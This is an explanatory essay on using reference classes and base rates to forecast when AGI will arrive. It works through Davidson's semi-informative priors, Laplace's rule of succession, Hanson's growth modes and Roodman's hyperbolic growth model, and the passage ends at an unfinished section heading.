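# Weighing Conflicting Reference Classes for the Arrival of AGI

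## What reference classes are and why AGI has several

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It has been a central aim of AI research since the field took shape at Dartmouth College in 1956, and people have often tried to forecast when it will arrive. One way is to study the technology itself, for example by estimating how much computation AGI would need and when somebody could afford it. Another is to set the technology aside and look at history, such as how long other ambitious research projects took or how often a new technology transforms the economy. A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses for such a comparison. AGI fits into several reference classes, which give very different forecasts.

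### AGI and transformative AI

The definition of AGI above follows Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a forecast written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Many forecasts are instead about transformative AI, a term Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used for AI that sets off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative AI is thus defined by its effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. *Transformative AI*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, makes much the same distinction.

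The bar for "transformative" is higher than the word suggests. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because people often call AI a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same thing. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) classes even surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments against dissent as far short of transformative.

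Transformative AI and AGI could arrive in either order, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other. Karnofsky's fuller definition of transformative AI includes AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, and such a system might still be worse than people at many other tasks. AGI might also exist for years before the economy changed much. Even forecasts that use the same term can be predicting different things. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a number of forecasts and warned that any average mixes predictions of slightly different things. One team in its review, Samotsvety, was forecasting a machine that could pass for a human under hostile questioning when compared with a top-5% human who had access to experts. Another forecast was for the emulation of a whole human brain. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast based on the computing power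 of brains is among the best known, later moved her dates earlier, partly because she had lowered her estimate of what would count as transformative.

### The outside view

A student has an essay due in two weeks and wants to predict when she will finish. She could work from her plan, which is to go to the library on Monday, write a draft by Thursday and revise at the weekend, finishing several days early. This is an inside view, a forecast made from the details of the case. She could instead look at when she finished her last ten essays. This is an outside view, a forecast made from past cases that she treats as similar. Those ten essays are her reference class. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within the class. If she finished eight of the ten essays the day before the deadline, the base rate for finishing then is 80%.

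A student's past essays are usually a better guide to when the next one will be finished than the student's plan. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early, finished one day early, and reported that they had finished one day early before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked undergraduates to name a piece of coursework they meant to finish within the week. On average the students expected to need 5.8 days and took 10.7, and they finished only 37% of the projects by the time they had predicted. Students near the end of an honours thesis expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than half of them finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. When the researchers had another group think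 aloud while predicting, 71% of the students' remarks concerned their plans and 7% concerned relevant past work.

Base rates can mislead too, even for homework. In a further experiment, students recalled that they usually finished short assignments about a day before the deadline. Given a week for a new one, they finished in 4.3 days on average, nearly three days early. Buehler and colleagues point out that if the students had predicted their usual result, they would have been far too pessimistic. Some students had to connect their history to the new assignment before predicting, and 60% of them finished by the time they predicted, against 29% of those who predicted without this prompt. Their typical error was no smaller, though, and they guessed too late about as often as too early.

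The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their paper *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people neglect distributional information even when they have it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes seeing this happen in his own team, which was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education in the 1970s. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they would need, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The book ended up taking eight years.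 Fox had guessed about two, like the others, even though he already knew how similar teams had fared.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke. In general, he claims only that a properly chosen reference class gives a baseline, which is the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for whatever else she knows. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) was an early paper to use the terms, and it traces over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view.

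That claim depends heavily on the class being properly chosen. Kahneman and Tversky made choosing the class the first step of their procedure and noted that an expert will usually think of several. To predict the sales of a new book, one could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but lumps together books that have little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may well sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. For some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukemia would be found, they doubted that much relevant history existed at all.

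### Why AGI has several classes

The leukemia question looks much more like AGI than the essay does. Yudkowsky compares the student's next essay to another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls, because it differs from the past essays no more than they differ from each other. Nobody has built an AGI yet, so its arrival has no such set of past cases. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had written on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not need so strict a match.

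Kahneman and Tversky suggested partly solving the problem by changing the quantity being compared. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget can be compared quite well, even though their development costs may be impossible to compare. Forecasters of AGI do something similar when they ask how likely a goal of this sort is to be achieved in any one year of effort, or how much the world economy grows between one upheaval and the next. These comparisons are looser than what Kahneman meant, and Davidson acknowledges that he is extending the term "outside view" to cover weaker analogies.

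He illustrates the approach with a thought experiment. He asks what you should expect if you had been in isolation since AI research began, and each year had learned only the number of researchers, the amount of computation, and that AGI had not yet arrived. You would know nothing about how any AI system works, but you would still know several general things about AGI, and each would suggest a different part of history to compare it with.

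AGI is a goal of a well-funded scientific field, so it can be compared with earlier research goals such as the atomic bomb and the moon landing. The bomb was built by 1945, although physicists in 1930 did not know of the strong nuclear force. The moon landing came in 1969, within seventy years of a time when no aeroplane could stay in the air. Davidson admits that such a list favours successes. If AGI depends on a single deep insight, a closer match might be a famous mathematical conjecture, and the question becomes how long such conjectures stay open.

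You would also know that AGI would transform work and society. Davidson finds only two good precedents for that in the last ten thousand years, the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Hanson treats the same upheavals as changes in the rate of growth. Hunters, farmers and industrial societies each doubled their numbers or their output far faster than the people before them, so AGI might be the next such jump. The most ordinary description of AGI is as the next milestone for a field that has already passed many. One model in Epoch AI's review counts the important discoveries in AI since 1945 and projects their pace forward.

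The list of possible reference classes for AGI has no natural end. Davidson's reviewers proposed hard business problems, the gap between the first idea of a technology and its realisation (Babbage to Turing, for computers), and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold. A LessWrong contributor grouped the expectation of radical change from AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he took to have a success rate of zero. AGI resembles the members of each class in some respect, and people have long disputed which resemblances should count.

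### Reading a forecast as a curve

Forecasters usually give a curve rather than a single year. It shows, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. The curve never falls, since an AGI that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The chance of arrival within a period is the curve's height at the end of the period minus its height at the start. Davidson's central estimates are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which leaves 12% for the years between and 80% for arrival after 2100 or never. He gives some weight to AGI being impossible, so his curve need not reach 100%.

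A curve that reaches 20% in 2100 gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within the lifetime of people already born, but its median falls after this century, so it is easy to misread as a prediction that AGI is centuries away. The late median comes from the curve's long tail, which a simple version of Davidson's model can explain. The model starts with a 1 in 300 chance of success in 1957, the first year of effort, and lowers that chance slightly after every year without success. By 2021 the yearly chance is 1 in 364. If it stayed there, the curve would cross 50% around 2270 and 90% around 2860. But each further failure lowers it again, so the curve flattens as it rises, reaching 10% around 2060, 50% around 2380, and 90% only after the year 5000.

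The median of 2380 is a poor basis for planning. It depends on the assumption that forecasters will learn nothing in the meantime except that AGI has not arrived, and a modest change in the starting chance would move it by centuries. The probability that such a model gives for AGI by 2036 or 2100 is more useful than its median.

### How far apart the answers are

In Epoch AI's review, whose figures date from about 2022–23, all three outside-view models had medians after 2100, and the one that counts discoveries had a median after the year 3000. Cotra's model, the inside-view model that Epoch's staff rated highest, had a median of 2052. AI has advanced a great deal since then and none of these dates is a current estimate, but the gap between the methods is far too wide for a few years of progress to explain. Outside-view estimates also vary widely. Davidson's own range for AGI by 2036, after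 he had weighed his reference classes and allowed for the growth of the field, ran from 1% to 18%.

To combine the classes into one forecast, a forecaster has to extract a curve from each class, decide which classes to include, weight them, and average the results. She has to revise the weights as years pass without AGI, because classes that implied an early arrival was likely will have predicted worse than those that did not. She also needs some evidence that the procedure predicts well. Every stage requires judgment, including some that look like arithmetic. When Epoch AI combined its models, the resulting dates depended heavily on the weights and even more on the averaging method.

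## Getting a date from past technology projects and research effort

Past projects supply durations, such as the fifteen years between the physics of 1930 and the atomic bomb. To turn durations into a probability of AGI by some year, a forecaster also has to account for the decades of work already spent without success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), the full report behind the summary described above, does this with one formula for every class. Each class has to supply only a first-trial probability, the chance one would have given AGI in the first year of serious effort, before seeing any failures. Very different kinds of history can therefore be compared on the same scale.

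### The formula

Starting with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is like having watched 300 years of similar effort before AI research began and seen one success and 299 failures. Each real year of failure adds one to the total number of years. Counting from 1957, there had been 64 such years by the end of 2020, making the record one success in 364 years and the chance for 2021 1/364. If 2021 also passed without success, the chance for 2022 would be 1/365.

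To get the chance over several years, it is easiest to work out the chance that all of them fail. That is 363/364 for 2021, 364/365 for 2022, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. When these fractions are multiplied together, each top number cancels the bottom number before it, and only 363/379 is left. The chance that at least one year succeeds is the remainder, 16/379, or 4.2%. In general, with a first-trial probability of 1/m, N failed trials so far and k trials to come:

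chance of success in the next k trials = k / (m − 1 + N + k)

When N is zero, this reaches 50% after m − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years of starting. Davidson mostly uses the formula to solve for m, after judging how likely a field like AI was to succeed in its first 50 or 100 years. A one-in-four chance within a century gives a first-trial probability of about 1/300, and even odds within fifty years give about 1/50.

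The size of m also determines how much the failures matter. Sixty-four failures cut a yearly chance of 1/50 to 1/114, but a chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't be relying much on the decades of failed attempts. They must, in effect, have started from the view that AGI would probably take many centuries of research.

Davidson tested two other choices, including the start date, and both matter less than m. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy the computing power of a brain, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern science. Weighting each year by its technological progress raises the figure to 3.1%.

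The other choice is how firmly to hold the starting estimate. One imagined success in 300 years and ten in 3,000 give the same first-trial probability, but the estimate based on the longer record falls more slowly as failures accumulate. Davidson chose between them by asking which revisions seemed sensible. If you began with a chance of 1/100 a year, fifty years of failure should perhaps bring you down to 1/150, which is what one imagined success implies. A tenth of a success would bring you down to 1/600, which he thought was far too large a drop, and ten successes only to 1/105. He considered anything from half a success to one reasonable, and using half would lower the 4.2% to 3.6%.

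### Laplace's rule

The formula generalises Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which amounts to imagining one success and one failure before the first observation (the case m = 2).

For AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. With one-month trials, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%, and with two-year trials it falls to 83%. Davidson avoids this dependence by first fixing the chance of AGI over some long period. Shorter trials then get a smaller first-trial probability, so the forecast hardly changes.

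Laplace's rule fails here because it leaves out everything people knew before the first trial. Davidson compares it to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. Most buildings last much longer, and ambitious research usually takes more than a year.

### Is AGI like a series of lottery draws?

The formula wrongly treats each year as a draw with the same unknown chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other things had to come first. Davidson therefore also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25% and varied the number of achievements. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because these models put less probability on the early decades, which leaves more for the later ones.

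This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements are still missing. In an illustration that starts from Laplace's rule, Davidson supposes that one or more independent problems have each gone unsolved despite 64 years of effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one problem, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. Anyone confident that several unrelated obstacles remain, rather than just one, should therefore give a probability well below the formula's. Judging how many remain requires looking at AI itself, which this method is meant to avoid.

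### Ambitious goals of scientific fields

Davidson's most favourable class consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is trying to build. He counts a technology as feasible if many experts think it will eventually be possible and a fair number think it could happen within decades.

*Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists the evidence. Physicists went from not knowing about the electron in 1895 to the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Chemists went from Lavoisier's list of elements in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871. Most of today's classes of antibiotic reached the market between 1900 and 1962. The full report gives eleven examples with a median of 75 years. The supplement's list yields that number if DNA counts twice, once up to the discovery of how genes make proteins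 and once up to gene editing. The durations then range from 15 years for the atomic bomb to 148 for steam power.

The times on this list do not all measure the same thing, though. The time for steam runs from the first commercial engine, in 1712, to when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The time for solar panels also starts with a working panel. Both measure how long an invention took to become widely used, whereas the question about AGI is how long the invention itself will take. Several of the other achievements were hardly goals at the start. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, because nobody knew what it would have to explain. The list is good evidence that science can advance very far in a lifetime, but much weaker evidence about how often a field reaches a target it set in advance, which is the rate needed for this reference class.

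Taken at face value, the durations on the list suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic figure and 1/300 as his conservative one. The lower figure includes a threefold reduction for failed projects missing from the list. He also notes that AGI may be unusually ambitious and might consist of thousands of systems that have to be developed separately. But he argues that fields tend to abandon hopeless goals, so the persistence of AI research is a mild sign that it belongs with the successes.

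Davidson's lower bound is 1/3000, which corresponds to a 3% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. He judges that anything lower would be overconfident, given how much science has achieved. So the figures from this class differ by a factor of sixty, and none of them comes from counting successes and failures. He still gives this class the most weight of the four.

### Transformative technologies

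AGI would also belong to the class of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two precedents in ten thousand years, or 1 in 5,000 a year, a rate that would make AGI this century very unlikely.

Technology now changes far faster than it did for most of those ten thousand years, so instead of using that rate, Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. A year with 2% progress is twice as likely to bring one as a year with 1%. The chance for 1957 is then between 1/40 and 1/130, depending on how one measures progress in the distant past. AGI is only one of the transformations that might have come next, so its own chance should be lower. The full report therefore sets an upper limit of 1/130, which he rounds to 1/100 in the summary.

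The adjustment for progress multiplies the original rate by about 40 to 125, so it affects the result far more than anything in the historical record. The adjustment is a reasonable assumption, but two cases are not enough to test it. The limit is also proportional to the number of cases, so someone who accepts only the Industrial Revolution would halve it, and Davidson concedes that there may be no past development as large as AGI. The class can only lower a forecast, because a limit of 1/130 is compatible with any lower chance, including zero.

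### Other technologies that people are trying to build

Another of Davidson's reference classes is a check on his own reasoning. If we should give AGI a fair chance of being developed because a serious field is pursuing it, we should do the same for other transformative technologies that serious fields are pursuing. If we set those chances too high, the method will predict far more technological revolutions than anyone expects.

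Davidson supposes that there were ten such technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive within ten years. From this he derives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. Lowering the expected number to fewer than 0.25 lowers the limit to 1/300. The formula gives roughly consistent results. If people had sought all ten since 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would imply about 0.6 arrivals in the ten years after 2020, and 1/300 about 0.27.

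The logic seems sound, but the inputs are guesses. The number ten depends on what counts as transformative, and the expected number of arrivals is a technology forecast, much like the AGI forecast it is supposed to constrain. Davidson says he puts very little weight on the exact figures.

### Mathematical conjectures

The class of mathematical conjectures, which fits best if AGI depends on one deep idea, is the only one of the four with a proper dataset. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The group used a standard method from medical statistics that takes account of unsolved conjectures as well as solved ones. The share of conjectures still unsolved halves about every 117 years, which gives an open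 conjecture a 1/170 chance of being solved each year.

The sample has its own biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually proved it, which would make conjectures look easier than they are. A conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which would make conjectures look harder than they are. Bergal also warns that few conjectures in the data are old enough to show what happens at the longest durations.

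This rate also fits awkwardly into Davidson's formula. A constant halving time means that a conjecture's chance of being resolved next year does not depend on how long it has been open, but the formula lowers the chance after every failure. Starting from 1/170, the formula gives a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, whereas a constant 1/170 a year would give 9.0%. The formula can be defended because nobody knows how hard AGI is, so each failure is evidence about its difficulty. The same reasoning should apply to new conjectures, whose difficulty is also unknown, yet the data show little sign that the rate of resolution slows as they age.

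The larger problem is that AI now proves conjectures. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). At a rate of 1/170 per problem per year, mathematicians would need about five years to settle two problems out of 68.

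In November 2026 AI also helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as the publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis had stood for 167 years, which is not unusual, because with a halving time of 117 years more than a third of conjectures last at least that long.

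From now on, the rate at which mathematical conjectures are proved or disproved will depend on how good AI becomes, so using that rate to forecast AGI would assume part of the answer. The rate up to 2020 still shows how long mathematicians took without AI, but it is a poor guide to how long an open problem in AI will last if AI can help solve it.

### The figures at the end of 2026

Davidson's calendar-year figures for 2036 are out of date because six more years have passed. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed trials, and 10 will remain.

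| Class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of a scientific field, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| Goals of a scientific field, conservative | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Goals of a scientific field, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Transformative technologies | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% | at most 4.8% |
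| Other technologies now sought | at most 1/100 | at most 8.9% | at most 5.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability was 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. At 1/1000, the chance is now 0.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives his best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting chance by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have implied a chance of about 15% by then.

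Each figure in the last column is lower than the one beside it by the same proportion, because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The extra failures have little effect on them. There are still 74 trials between the end of 2026 and 2100, and 1/300 gives a 17% chance that one of them succeeds.

Still, it is strange that the near-term figures fell over six years in which AI advanced so much. The method records only whether AGI has arrived, so a year in which AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis counts as a failed trial, just like a year in which nothing happens. Davidson lists this as a weakness and offers his results only as a starting point, for people to adjust after looking at the state of the field. That adjustment was probably modest in 2021, but it needs to be much larger now.

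### Counting researchers

The method can account for the amount of AI research without examining how AI works. A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since a field with ten thousand researchers gets more done in a year than a field with ten. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, measured in researcher-years.

The obvious alternative is to count each researcher-year as one trial. But the number of researchers has grown exponentially, so nearly all the trials would fall in the most recent years, and most of the forecast's probability would fall within about two decades. Even after a thousand years of growing effort without AGI, the forecast would give the next year as high a probability as ever.

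Davidson uses an economic model from Charles Jones to justify treating percentage increases in research as trials. In the model, technology improves each year by δ·L·A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Through the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. When φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in total research always raises the level of technology by about 2%. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so equal percentage increases in research count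 as equal trials.

To keep the results comparable, Davidson sets one trial equal to a year of growth in a typical field. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2014. In his preferred source for AI, the number of published papers grew by 11% a year over two decades, so AI research had 11/4, or 2.75, trials a year. At that rate, the 64 years to 2020 contain 176 failed trials and the next 16 years contain 44 more trials. The formula gives 44/519, or 8.5%, and the full report's more exact growth rates give 7.9%. The summary mistakenly prints the rate as 3.75 trials a year, which would have given 10%.

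Nearly tripling the number of trials only doubles the forecast probability, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. The change has almost the same effect as raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/110 while still counting trials in years.

Davidson's sources gave estimates of AI research growth from 3% to 21% a year, and his data stop around 2020. The table shows what different growth rates imply from the end of 2026, if each held from 1956 to 2036. It assumes a first-trial probability of 1/300.

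| Yearly growth in AI research | Trials a year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 7% | 1.75 | 4.0% |
| 11% | 2.75 | 5.3% |
| 16% | 4 | 6.5% |
| 21% | 5.25 | 7.3% |

No steady growth rate, however fast, could raise the result above 12.5%, because only ten of the eighty years from 1957 to 2036 remain. A recent acceleration would raise it less than one might expect, because trials depend on growth in the total stock of research, which takes years to catch up with a jump in the number of researchers.

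The choice of a typical field also matters. Some fields in the data Davidson used grew by up to 8.6% a year. If that is normal, AI's growth looks much less exceptional, and his original estimate of 8% falls to 5%. The method also does not account for why AI research grew so fast. People may have joined the field because it was making progress, in which case the growth is evidence that AGI is closer, apart from the extra research it produces.

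### Counting computation

Many researchers think AI progress depends heavily on training computation. Davidson's last kind of trial is a percentage increase in the computation used to train the largest system to date.

Davidson used a finding from OpenAI to convert between computation and research. Over seven years, better methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. AI research roughly doubled in the same period, so one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Since a 4% increase in research counts as one trial, so does an increase of about 20% in computation. The conversion is based on a single task, and Davidson calls it merely suggestive.

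He started the count with what one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by eleven factors of ten, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3. Together these make nearly eighteen factors of ten, or about 220 failed trials. For 2036 he assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper, and that the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. This adds about 42 trials at the low end and 80 at the high end. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives about 7% and 13%, close to the full report's results.

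Davidson's central figure for computation is higher, at 15%, because he averaged this approach with others based on biology. In one of these, he assumes even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. In another, he raises that threshold to all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, which is vastly more. The forecast is still high because he also assumes that AGI was impossible until a training run could match two weeks of a brain's computation. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that amount, so very few trials had yet failed. Counting trials only from that point raises the forecast from about 12% to 17%. Davidson acknowledges that the biological approaches fit awkwardly in an outside view, since they rest on a theory of what AGI requires.

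Growth in computation since 2020 affects the forecast in two opposite ways. On Davidson's high-spending path, computation goes through a little over six tenfold increases between 2020 and 2036. Each tenfold increase that developers have already made without reaching AGI takes about two percentage points off the 13%. Each further tenfold increase that a forecaster expects before 2036, beyond what Davidson assumed, adds slightly less than two. Rapid growth in computation therefore raises the forecast only if much of it is still to come.

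## Getting a date from growth trends and AI milestones

AGI looks a little harder to achieve with each year that passes without it, according to the formula for past projects. But if a forecaster uses the trend in a steadily growing quantity, each year without AGI still brings that quantity closer to the level they think matters. Economists have projected world economic output this way from thousands of years of data, and AI researchers have projected the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete from about seven years of data.

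### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, assembled 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He measured output by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence level. A few long periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, fit the whole series with an average error below 2%. His preferred version has three:

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
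|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The last row looks odd because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, industry takes over gradually from the older, slower mode, so the whole economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.

Hunting lasted about two million years and farming less than seven thousand, but each multiplied output a few hundredfold. If the industrial mode also lasts for about eight doublings, one can estimate when it will end by counting the doublings so far and projecting the rest. In Hanson's preferred version, all of these doublings have already happened, and the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. If he instead counts how often a mode's own contribution doubles while that mode is dominant, he gets 2067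 or 2075. A simpler version with four modes gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. Treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, with about 16 doublings in size, gives 2072, 2120 or 2162, depending on the method of counting. These dates span two centuries, although they all come from one author and one set of data.

Hanson's estimate of how fast the next mode would grow is much more consistent. Each mode grew about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before, and a similar jump from a doubling time of 6.3 years would have the economy doubling every one to two weeks. He also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. His preferred version then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and the prediction was too low mainly because the model dated industry's takeover to around 2060. Hanson concluded that the method is less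 reliable for timing than for growth rates.

### From modes to probabilities

*Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay that Epoch AI included among its outside-view models, turns Hanson's count into a probability curve. In its main version, a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has lasted, but nobody knows what that chance is. The evidence consists of two completed modes, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the current one, which has lasted about 10. That makes 26.4 doublings in which two modes ended. The essay gets its curve by simulation, but its assumptions lead to a simple formula:

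chance that the current mode ends within k more doublings = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + k))²

The growth formula is very close to Davidson's formula for projects. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failures, Davidson's formula is 1 − 363/(363 + k), where k is in years. The growth formula has a square because the record contains two endings, whereas Davidson imagines one success.

The world economy now doubles about every 20 years. Counting from 2022, the formula gives a 3% chance of a new growth mode by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. Epoch AI, which interpolated some of its figures, lists 3%, 8% and 21% for the same years. The chance reaches 50% after another 11 doublings, in about 2240.

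These are probabilities of a new growth mode, whatever its cause. The essay gives AI a 65% chance of being the cause, which would cut the 21% to about 14%. Epoch AI did not make that reduction. One reason not to, given in the essay, is that AGI would probably soon follow if something else sped up the economy tenfold.

The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few modes that last far longer than the rest. Under this distribution, the chance of a mode ending falls as the mode goes on. With the same data, it gives only about 8% by 2100 and does not reach 50% until after the year 5000. The author prefers the exponential version because the Pareto one gives weight to thousands of doublings in a single mode, and 9,000 doublings may be physically impossible. That is a good objection to the far end of the curve but a much weaker one to the forecast for this century, where the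 choice of distribution changes the probability by a factor of three and two completed modes are too few to settle which is right.

The author used the model to argue against early dates. It gives about a 14% chance of a new mode within two doublings, or roughly 40 years. Raising that to 50% would take evidence about six times more likely if the change is near than if it is not. The author thought AI had produced no such evidence, but that was before 2023. The author also observes that earlier transitions gave less than half a doubling of warning. So ordinary growth today is weak evidence against a transition in the next few decades.

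### Roodman's curve

The same history can be read as one long acceleration instead of a few steps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model of this kind to output since 10,000 BC. In his model, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, with random shocks for events such as plagues and wars.

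Roodman uses a small example to show why growth might accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment it has two units of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

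Growth like this reaches infinity by a definite date. If the first doubling takes a century and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the model implies about a 10% chance that the date falls by 2036.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth. When he added natural resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed as the resources ran out. The 16-year range also assumes the equation is right, and Roodman's own tests cast doubt on that. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the paths the model projected from earlier data. It was surprisingly high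 again in 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. The curve he drew through the data puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars, compared with about $125 trillion if it grew 3% a year from 2019.

Earlier curves of this shape have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Hanson fitted such a curve to his own data for comparison, and it reached infinity in 2004. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a newer version of Roodman's work, still gives a median of 2047.

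Neither steps nor a smooth curve fits the record well. In the discussion below *Phase transitions and AGI*, a critic cited estimates that Britain's economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781. At that rate it would double in a little over a century, which is far too fast for Hanson's farming mode and far too slow for his industrial one. The essay's author conceded that this favoured a smoother model. The oldest numbers are also very uncertain. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates underlie much of Hanson's series, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Choosing steps or a smooth curve changes the median by about two centuries, but the data are too poor to show which is right.

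### Challenges that AI has met

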